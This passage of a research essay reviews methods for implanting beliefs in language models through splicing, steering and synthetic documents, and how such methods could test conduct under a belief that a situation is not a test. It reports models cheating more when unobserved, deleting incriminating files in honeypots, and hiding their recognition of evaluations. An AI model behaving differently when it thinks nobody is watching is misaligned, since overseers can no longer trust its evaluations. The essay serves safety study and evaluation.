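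One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far this spread, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Prompting and training on documents both affected such answers, although less so for blatant falsehoods. Weight editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others.

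They then tested whether the model would keep these beliefs when challenged. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The model often gave up prompted beliefs but mostly kept those from synthetic documents, except for some of the most implausible ones. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, beliefs from synthetic documents also persisted when the model reasoned for longer before answering.

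The same model could pass one test of belief and fail another. After training on documents about a false inverse-cube law of gravity, it used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. So there may be no single answer to whether a model believes an implanted fact.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences in the activations. Their summary reports that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from prompts or from documents. For a harder test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model by training it on documents, then trained probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts they hadn't been trained on, but missed several of the most plausible ones. This could mean that the model still represents most of the falsehoods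 as false. It could also mean that the probes detect how surprising a claim is rather than whether the model believes it.

The prompting results suggest that one test can't replace another. A spliced model might plan a route through the door but give up the belief that it is open as soon as someone questions it. The weight-editing results suggest that narrow changes may not be enough. Like a narrow splice, AlphaEdit changes a few associations and relies on the model to work out the consequences, which the model often didn't do. But a splice copies activations that the model computed while reading about an open door, and these may already encode some of the consequences.

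The synthetic documents worked well partly because they were varied. By analogy, a donor story might give a more robust splice if it also mentioned a draught and people walking in from the garden, rather than differing in only one word. Mara's door is an easy case because only one word in the story contradicts the new belief. A splice about gravity would conflict with much of what the model has learned.

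### Prompts and steering in log-odds

Slocum and colleagues mostly asked whether an implanted belief holds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat belief as a quantity that both prompts and steering can move. They studied whether a model takes on a persona, such as a psychopathic one. The prompt contains $N$ example questions with the answers the persona would give, and the researchers add $m$ times a steering vector for the persona to the activations. If $c$ is the hypothesis that the persona applies, $c'$ that it doesn't, and $x$ the prompt, their formula is

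$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the persona, which is 0 when the two hypotheses are equally likely. The constant $b$ is the starting point, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence from the examples. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new example counts for less than the one before. Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

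Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the model's prior, the probability it starts from. However, both are added to the log-odds, so the formula would look the same if steering were extra evidence.

This worked example uses the invented values $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so $N$ examples contribute $\sqrt N$. The table gives the probability that the model answers as the persona would.

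| Examples in the prompt | No steering | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

With 16 examples, two units of steering switch the model from usually rejecting the persona to usually adopting it. With no examples, the same steering adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the model still rejects the persona almost nine times out of ten. The number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero is

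$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 36 examples without steering, 16 with one unit of steering and 4 with two. A small change in steering can therefore have a large effect near this boundary and almost none far from it.

The formula fits well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely. They used five personas with 1,000 yes-or-no questions each, and fitted the four constants on some steering strengths to predict the results at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average across personas, and the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The persona's answer was "yes" to exactly half of the questions, so a vector that just made "yes" more likely could not explain the results.

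The pattern doesn't hold when the steering is very strong, and in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. A more basic limitation is that Bigelow and colleagues assume the probability of a persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona. The good fit shows that prompts and steering move answers along a common scale, but it doesn't show that the resulting state is coherent or that the model uses it in its plans.

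If the formula also holds for beliefs about a situation, we can use it to say what surviving a challenge should mean. Suppose the splice leaves the model with log-odds of 2 that the door is open, a probability of 88%. A user then says "I tried the door and it was locked", which the model considers nine times as likely if the door is locked as if it is open. This subtracts $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ and leaves log-odds of -0.2, or 45%. It is therefore sensible for the model to doubt that the door is open, and a model that keeps saying "open" whatever it reads just has a stuck answer. The experimenter should check whether the challenge shifts the spliced model's log-odds about as much as it shifts those of a model that has read about an open door.

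### Testing whether models notice altered activations

An altered state may also contain signs that something has interfered with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could report such interference. He made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. He added the vector in only some trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then correctly identified the thought.

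At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

Several groups have since tested open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and counted a coherent answer as a detection if the model claimed to detect an injection, even if it named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares versions of Gemma 3 27B to find out where this ability comes from. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect injections.

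*Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), reports the experiment closest to a splice. They steered a model only while it computed the stored keys and values for an earlier exchange with fixed wording. They then switched the steering off and asked the model about it, so the model had to rely on what remained in the stored activations. They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes".

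| Study and model | Setting | Reports an injection when there is one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Best layer and strength, correct concept required | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
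| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | Chat model with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | Before chat training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | After a text on how models could introspect | 39.9% | 0.8% |
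| Rivera and Africa, Qwen 2.5 32B | Trained to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

Before chat training, Gemma's outputs reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the reports were uninformative. The zeros elsewhere in the last column are imprecise, because no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

### What the reports track

These models detect that something is unusual much more reliably than they identify what it is. Qwen3-235B named the correct concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and 74.8% of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on the content of the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more sensitivity to content when they gave a model a list of nine concepts. It identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

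Some of the reports may also reflect a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions. At many layers, an injection made Qwen3-235B claim that another model had received one as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At a setting where this bias was small, Qwen still said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as if it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

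Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with real injections and none of the ordinary trials. Llama-3.1-70B did no better when "prompt manipulation" was an option. In one version of the test, it classified real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular, which would not require them to monitor their own activations.

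This is a strong objection to calling the ability introspection, but it matters less for splicing. An experimenter who wants the model to believe only that the door is open has a problem even if the model registers just a vague irregularity.

She also can't rule this out by asking the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues decoded intermediate layers and found a strong "yes" around layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers weakened it. In Gemma, removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection about sixfold. So a model may answer "no" even though its activations carry a clear sign of the intervention.

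### A belief with a warning attached

Suppose the spliced model tells Mara to try the door before giving up on the key. It may believe the door is probably open and suggest trying it to check. Or it may fully represent the door as open but answer cautiously because something about its own state is unusual. The answer is the same in both cases, but only the first case is evidence about what the model does when it believes a door is open.

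A control splice can help to separate the two. The experimenter copies activations from a differently worded story in which the door is also locked, chosen so that the copy changes the recipient's activations by about the same amount. If $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{locked}}$ are the changes in some measure of behaviour, such as how often the model recommends checking the door, then

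$$\text{effect of the belief} \approx \Delta_{\text{open}} - \Delta_{\text{locked}}$$

This works only if both splices are equally irregular for the model and the effects of belief and warning are additive. The control may not meet the first condition, because an open door contradicts the rest of the recipient story, while another locked door doesn't.

A model may detect an intervention without resisting it. Rivera and Africa used steering vectors to push models towards wrong answers to factual questions. In Gemma 2 9B, this worked 14.1% of the time before detection training and 39.6% after. One reason is that the untrained models more often became incoherent under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. So a model could report that someone has tampered with its activations and still say that Mara goes through the door.

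The opposite can happen without any such training. When McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It did so in only 3.8% of cases, but these would distort an experiment on beliefs because the model's later answers would no longer reflect the state the experimenter had set up.

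A model can also treat a synthesized state as its own. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional.

All these studies added steering vectors rather than copying activations from a second run. Most also told the model to look for an intervention. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% with an injection, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized the injected concept. A small splice between two similar stories may be harder to detect than these injections, because the copied vector comes from ordinary text. But the splice also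 leaves a contradiction between "locked" and the activations at "door", which a model could register without detecting anything odd about the activations themselves.

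## Testing a model's conduct on synthesized beliefs

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it misbehaves when given the chance. A model that detects the test may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is hard to interpret. Researchers call detecting a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. If experimenters could alter the model's activations so that it represented the test as real use, they could see how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

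The case for this kind of test has three premises:

1. No prompt can credibly convey some of the beliefs that matter most for safety, above all "this is not a test".
2. An intervention on the activations can induce these beliefs.
3. What the model does under an induced belief predicts what it will do when it reaches the same belief by itself.

### Telling a model that it isn't in a test

The sentence "this is not a test" can make a model more certain that it is being tested, because people with ordinary requests rarely write it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being tested, and the sentence appears in 1 in 100 tests but only 1 in 10,000 real conversations. Reading it should raise the odds of a test from 9:1 to 900:1.

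A statement that the model is being tested is easier to believe than a statement that it isn't, and it can change behaviour a lot. In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from one environment, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 cheats much less when it is sure it is being tested. They don't show what it would do if it were sure it wasn't.

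However, a plain denial sometimes works very well. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it takes a prompt for a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, X100, that behave this way, and then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning. The table gives the share of answers with the sign when the prompt identified the model as an X100. In the last three columns, the researchers also added a further statement to the prompt or steered the activations.

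| Questions | No further change | Prompt says "deployment" | Prompt says "not an evaluation" | Steering towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

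Donnelly and colleagues suggest that "deployment" had little effect because someone can still evaluate a deployed model. The denial worked better than steering on all five sets of questions.

But the sign is harmless, and this model gains nothing by doubting the prompt. It may also have treated the denial as an instruction to leave out the sign. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would have more reason to doubt the same sentence. So the first premise is plausible for the models that would worry developers most, but not for every model. An experimenter should therefore try the prompt first, since it takes almost no effort.

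### Steering in developers' system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes steering against evaluation awareness. The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting files that incriminate it. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it said the scenario looked like a test.

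Anthropic then steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token position. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant in a simulated test conversation with one in an ordinary conversation.

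Steering away from any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. With some of them it also misbehaved, in up to 8% or 9% of the honeypots, though most vectors gave 1% to 5% or nothing. As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random features of the same length. These reduced mentions of tests by less, and the model never misbehaved. The effect also depended on the test:

| Test | Mentions of a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct, steered | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
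|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The research sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few cases. In the financial test, even without steering, Sonnet 4.5 rarely said that it suspected a test, yet it never misbehaved. This is decent evidence of good conduct unless the model often recognized the test without saying so.

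The random features rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any strong change to its activations makes the model misbehave. But they are a matched control only for the ten labelled features. Anthropic scaled the four vectors from paired prompts separately and didn't give them a standard length, so the control doesn't show what an arbitrary vector of their size would do. One of these four produced the card's example of a changed decision, in which the model deleted incriminating files. The figure of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

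Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. Steering raised misconduct more in that version, in some cases above the level of Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good results came partly from recognizing tests and partly from real improvement.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It steered the model with three vectors, which represented awareness of a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences with similar structure but irrelevant content, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Anthropic steered about as strongly as it could while keeping garbled output negligible.

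Steering moderately increased misconduct in conversations where another AI model played the user. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Deception increased slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. In Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, inhibiting evaluation awareness raised deception more than it had in earlier models.

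A separate problem with the third vector in the Mythos Preview experiment is that steering with it may change the model's conduct as well as its beliefs. An agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching differs from other agents in both.

The later cards contain more evidence that models recognize tests. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being evaluated or graded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

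In November, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave a high score for evaluation awareness to 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score means that internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little information about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might take more care, or it might take a shortcut because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

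### Checking that the belief has changed

A model that stops mentioning tests may still believe it is in one. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation without prompting 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A drop in unprompted mentions is therefore weak evidence that steering changed the model's belief.

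A better check uses a model whose behaviour in tests and in deployment differs in a known way. Hua, Qin and colleagues built one for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. As Donnelly and colleagues summarize it, the model adds type hints to Python code (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. It also treats any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a sign of an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints, which brought it closer to its known deployment behaviour.

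This is direct evidence for the second and third premises, but it comes from an easy case. The model had learned during training which sign indicated a test, and whether to write type hints isn't a moral decision.

The model trained by Donnelly and colleagues recognizes tests by more natural cues, such as multiple-choice formats. Steering this model had 95% of the effect of the written denial on WildChat, but 9% on MMLU.

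This fits the log-odds formula from Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering has little effect on a model that is already nearly certain. The rates for MMLU and HarmBench correspond to similar shifts in the log-odds, about 3.5 and 3.3, even though most MMLU answers still had the sign and almost no HarmBench answers did. The comparison is rough because it pools many prompts, and the shifts for the other three sets range from 1.0 to 5.6.

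Steering can fail on tests that the model easily recognizes as tests, which is where developers most need it to work. The model may also notice that something has altered its activations, which would give it a new reason to suspect that it is being tested.

### Replacing the belief instead of shifting it

These experiments all used steering, mostly with averages over prompts, rather than splicing. A splice would copy the model's assessment of its situation from a run in real use. If a single direction carries this assessment, steering subtracts a fixed amount along that direction, while a splice replaces the recipient's value with the donor's.

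Suppose the value is 6 in an obvious test, 2 in a subtle one and -1 in real use. Steering that subtracts 4 changes the two test values to 2 and -2, so the model still treats the obvious test as a test. The splice sets both to -1, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess the right strength for each test.

Neither the system cards nor the studies by Hua et al. and Donnelly et al. report such a splice. It would require a run in which the model actually represents its situation as ordinary use, which is hard to verify. Donnelly et al. tried to predict from the activations whether their model would produce the section sign. They used linear probes and two newer methods, one that translates activations into likely words and one that trains a second model to answer questions about them. Just before the reasoning began, the best version of each method had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across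 four sets of prompts (0.5 is chance).

She would also need to choose the right direction to splice along. At the same point, the direction that worked best for steering was no better than chance as a detector, with a median AUROC of 0.485. A direction can change the behaviour without being a good measure of the belief, so a splice along it might copy something other than the belief.

Finally, the change would have to last. The model still attends to the prompt as it writes, so a suspicious email there may restore its belief that it is in a test, much as the model in Rayworld returned to the disc's old path. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by steering at every token position, and a splice would probably also need to be repeated during generation.

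### From induced conduct to ordinary conduct

The best argument for the third premise is that steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the later layers respond to a belief regardless of how it arose, the model should make the same decisions when it forms that belief in real use.

To look for evidence of this in ordinary runs, Anthropic sampled ten responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 honeypots and measured four of the features used for steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. This suggests the features play some role in the model's ordinary decisions, but Anthropic stresses that the relationship is weak.

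The steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic says is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. Steering might have made it take every available action without considering the ethics, or made it reason less well. In either case, the deletion would be a poor guide to what the model would do in real use.

An induced belief also differs from one the model forms itself in the evidence behind it. When a model concludes a situation is real, its context usually contains evidence of real people and real consequences, which may make it more careful. Steering against a feature for "fake or suspicious content" removes suspicion without supplying this evidence. The steered model could therefore behave worse than one that concluded from evidence that the situation is real.

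Even a correct prediction does not establish the model's motive. If misconduct rises when the model is less aware of a test, its good behavior may have been strategic. But Anthropic notes that recognizing a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles. Both explanations predict worse conduct in real use, though only the first implies that the model was hiding something.

### Testing on descriptions of inputs

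The idea of testing a model on situations that nobody can write out predates these experiments. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model misbehaves, then train it to behave well on them. This search misses inputs that nobody can produce yet. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. Developers can't construct that input, but the model could easily check the factors once someone published them.

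Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a variant called relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only describes the input, for example as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer with access to the model's internals then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. In 2019, Evan Hubinger formalized the idea roughly like this:

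$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a description, $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input in deployment fits it, and $P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha)$ is the probability of unacceptable behaviour if it does.

Christiano wanted to restrict the descriptions. "An input that contains X" is acceptable, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" isn't, because a model can't fairly be expected to behave well on inputs defined by their bad effect. The same restriction makes sense for activations. The model should behave well when a vector conveys only "this is not a test", but the test is unfair if the vector also conveys "behave badly".

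A synthesized belief serves the same purpose as the description, but the experimenter can run the model with that belief and observe how it behaves, so she doesn't need an overseer to predict its behavior.

Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but for a different purpose. It searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations $h_\theta(x)$ that makes the model misbehave, then trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well anyway:

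$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta,\,h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is a loss that is high when the model misbehaves, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Within this limit, the search may choose a change that matches no situation the model could encounter. The search may be useful for making a model more robust, but a failure it finds is weak evidence of how the model would behave in deployment. If developers train a model against a synthesized belief and later test it with the same one, the test is also weaker evidence, since the model may have learned to handle only that kind of intervention.

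Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, pose the problem in terms of text. Given a model that behaves well in context A but would misbehave in a related context B, the task is to find B. Running the model on a candidate context shows whether it misbehaves there, but no known method finds such contexts reliably. They suggest, among other things, finding the internal features that trigger the misconduct and then looking for text that activates them.

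The main difficulty is that almost any model will misbehave in some context. One commenter replied that someone who controls the input vector at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Irving and colleagues agree that such jailbreaks are a problem, and think a useful definition should be about contexts a model might reach without an adversary. Another commenter suggested searching only for plausible text. *ContextBench*, a later benchmark for this kind of search, reports that it is hard with current methods to trigger a chosen feature or behaviour strongly while keeping the text fluent.

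If a search after a steering experiment found an ordinary prompt that leads to the same misconduct, the experimenter would no longer need to assume that the altered state was a fair guide to how the model behaves on ordinary prompts.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm occurs when the intervention itself causes the misconduct. The vector may damage the model's reasoning or encode something besides the intended belief. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might represent ethical behaviour as well as evaluation awareness, but considers this less likely because neither the feature labels nor the paired prompts refer to good or bad conduct.

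A steering vector's label can be an unreliable guide to what the vector does. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as features for scheming did. A vector derived from training on one subject can also cause misconduct in others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies how adding the average difference in activations between a narrowly fine-tuned model and the original misaligns the model in other domains.

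False reassurance occurs when the belief doesn't take hold and the model behaves well because it still suspects a test. Suppose the belief takes hold in a share $q$ of the steered runs. Let $r$ be the rate of misconduct when it does, $r_0$ the rate when it doesn't, and $s$ the additional misconduct that the intervention causes directly. If these rates are small, then roughly

$$\text{observed rate} = q\,r + (1-q)\,r_0 + s$$

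Suppose the observed rate is 8% and the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so $r_0 = 0$. Then $r = (0.08 - s)/q$, and the same result is compatible with very different models:

| Share of runs in which the belief takes hold | Misconduct caused by the intervention | Implied misconduct under the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 0% | 80% |

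(The last row stretches the approximation, but with $s=0$ and $r_0=0$ the formula is exact.)

A result of zero can be misleading too. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the belief took hold in only a tenth of these runs, the rate of misconduct under the belief could be as high as about 30%. The random vectors in the system cards give an estimate of $s$ for general disruption but not for a vector that carries misconduct along with the belief. Counting how often the model mentions a test gives only a poor estimate of $q$.

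### Weighting by how often the state occurs

Even a correct value of $r$ applies to only one kind of situation. To predict how often a model will misbehave in deployment, the experimenter has to weight $r$ by how often the model will be in that situation and hold that belief.

Suppose one run in 1,000 offers the model a tempting opportunity, which makes 1,000 opportunities per million runs. With invented numbers, they might divide up like this:

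| What the model believes | Share of opportunities | Misconduct rate | Incidents per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a test | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| This is ordinary use | 69% | 2% | 13.8 |
| This is real, and nobody keeps records | 1% | 40% | 4 |
| All opportunities | 100% | 1.78% | 17.8 |

The developers would measure no misconduct in an ordinary test that the model always recognizes, and a rate of 40% in a steering experiment that induced the third belief. Neither figure is close to the 1.78% they would see across real opportunities, and quoting 40% as the model's rate of misconduct would overstate it by a factor of more than 20.

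Hubinger's formula gives 13.8 per million if the adversary may describe only one belief at a time, because it keeps only the larger of the two products. The estimate is always too low when misconduct occurs in several kinds of situation and no single description covers them all.

Severity matters as well as frequency. If the 4 incidents in the third row were attempts to disable a company's security systems, they could do far more harm than the 13.8 in the second. A deceptive model might also choose a rare signal because developers are unlikely to test for it. So a rate of 40% in a rare state can be a serious finding, as long as the developers report how rare they think the state is.

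The shares in the second column are the hardest part to estimate. Developers can't estimate them just by counting how often a model says it suspects a test, and the detectors Donnelly and colleagues tried were unreliable. For now, reporting a range of plausible shares is more honest than reporting one number.

### What a sound test would report

*SteerCheck* (2026) asks what controls and calibration researchers need before they attribute a change in behaviour to the concept that a steering vector is named after. For a test of conduct under the belief "this is not a test", the report should include at least the following:

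- **Evidence that the belief took hold.** The experimenter can calibrate the intervention on a model whose behaviour in tests and deployment is known, and report how much of the difference it removes. She should do this separately for obvious and subtle tests.
- **A comparison with prompting.** She should run the same scenarios with a written denial and no intervention.
- **All the vectors and strengths tried.** Reporting only the vector with the highest rate of misconduct exaggerates the effect. Each vector needs controls of its own size, including ones from neutral sentence pairs and ones for related traits such as sycophancy.
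- **The effect in conversations that the model already takes for real.** A vector that carries only the belief should change little there. New misconduct would suggest that the vector carries something else, and its rate gives an estimate of $s$.
- **Signs of damage.** These include scores on ordinary tasks at the same strength and the number of garbled transcripts left out. A check for unusual activity in later layers would help to detect some hidden pathways.
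- **Evidence from unaltered runs.** The features should predict conduct when nobody steers the model. Better still, a plausible text should lead to the same misconduct.
- **The estimated frequency of the situation and belief.** This should come with a range, the number of scenarios tested and a description of how serious the misconduct was.
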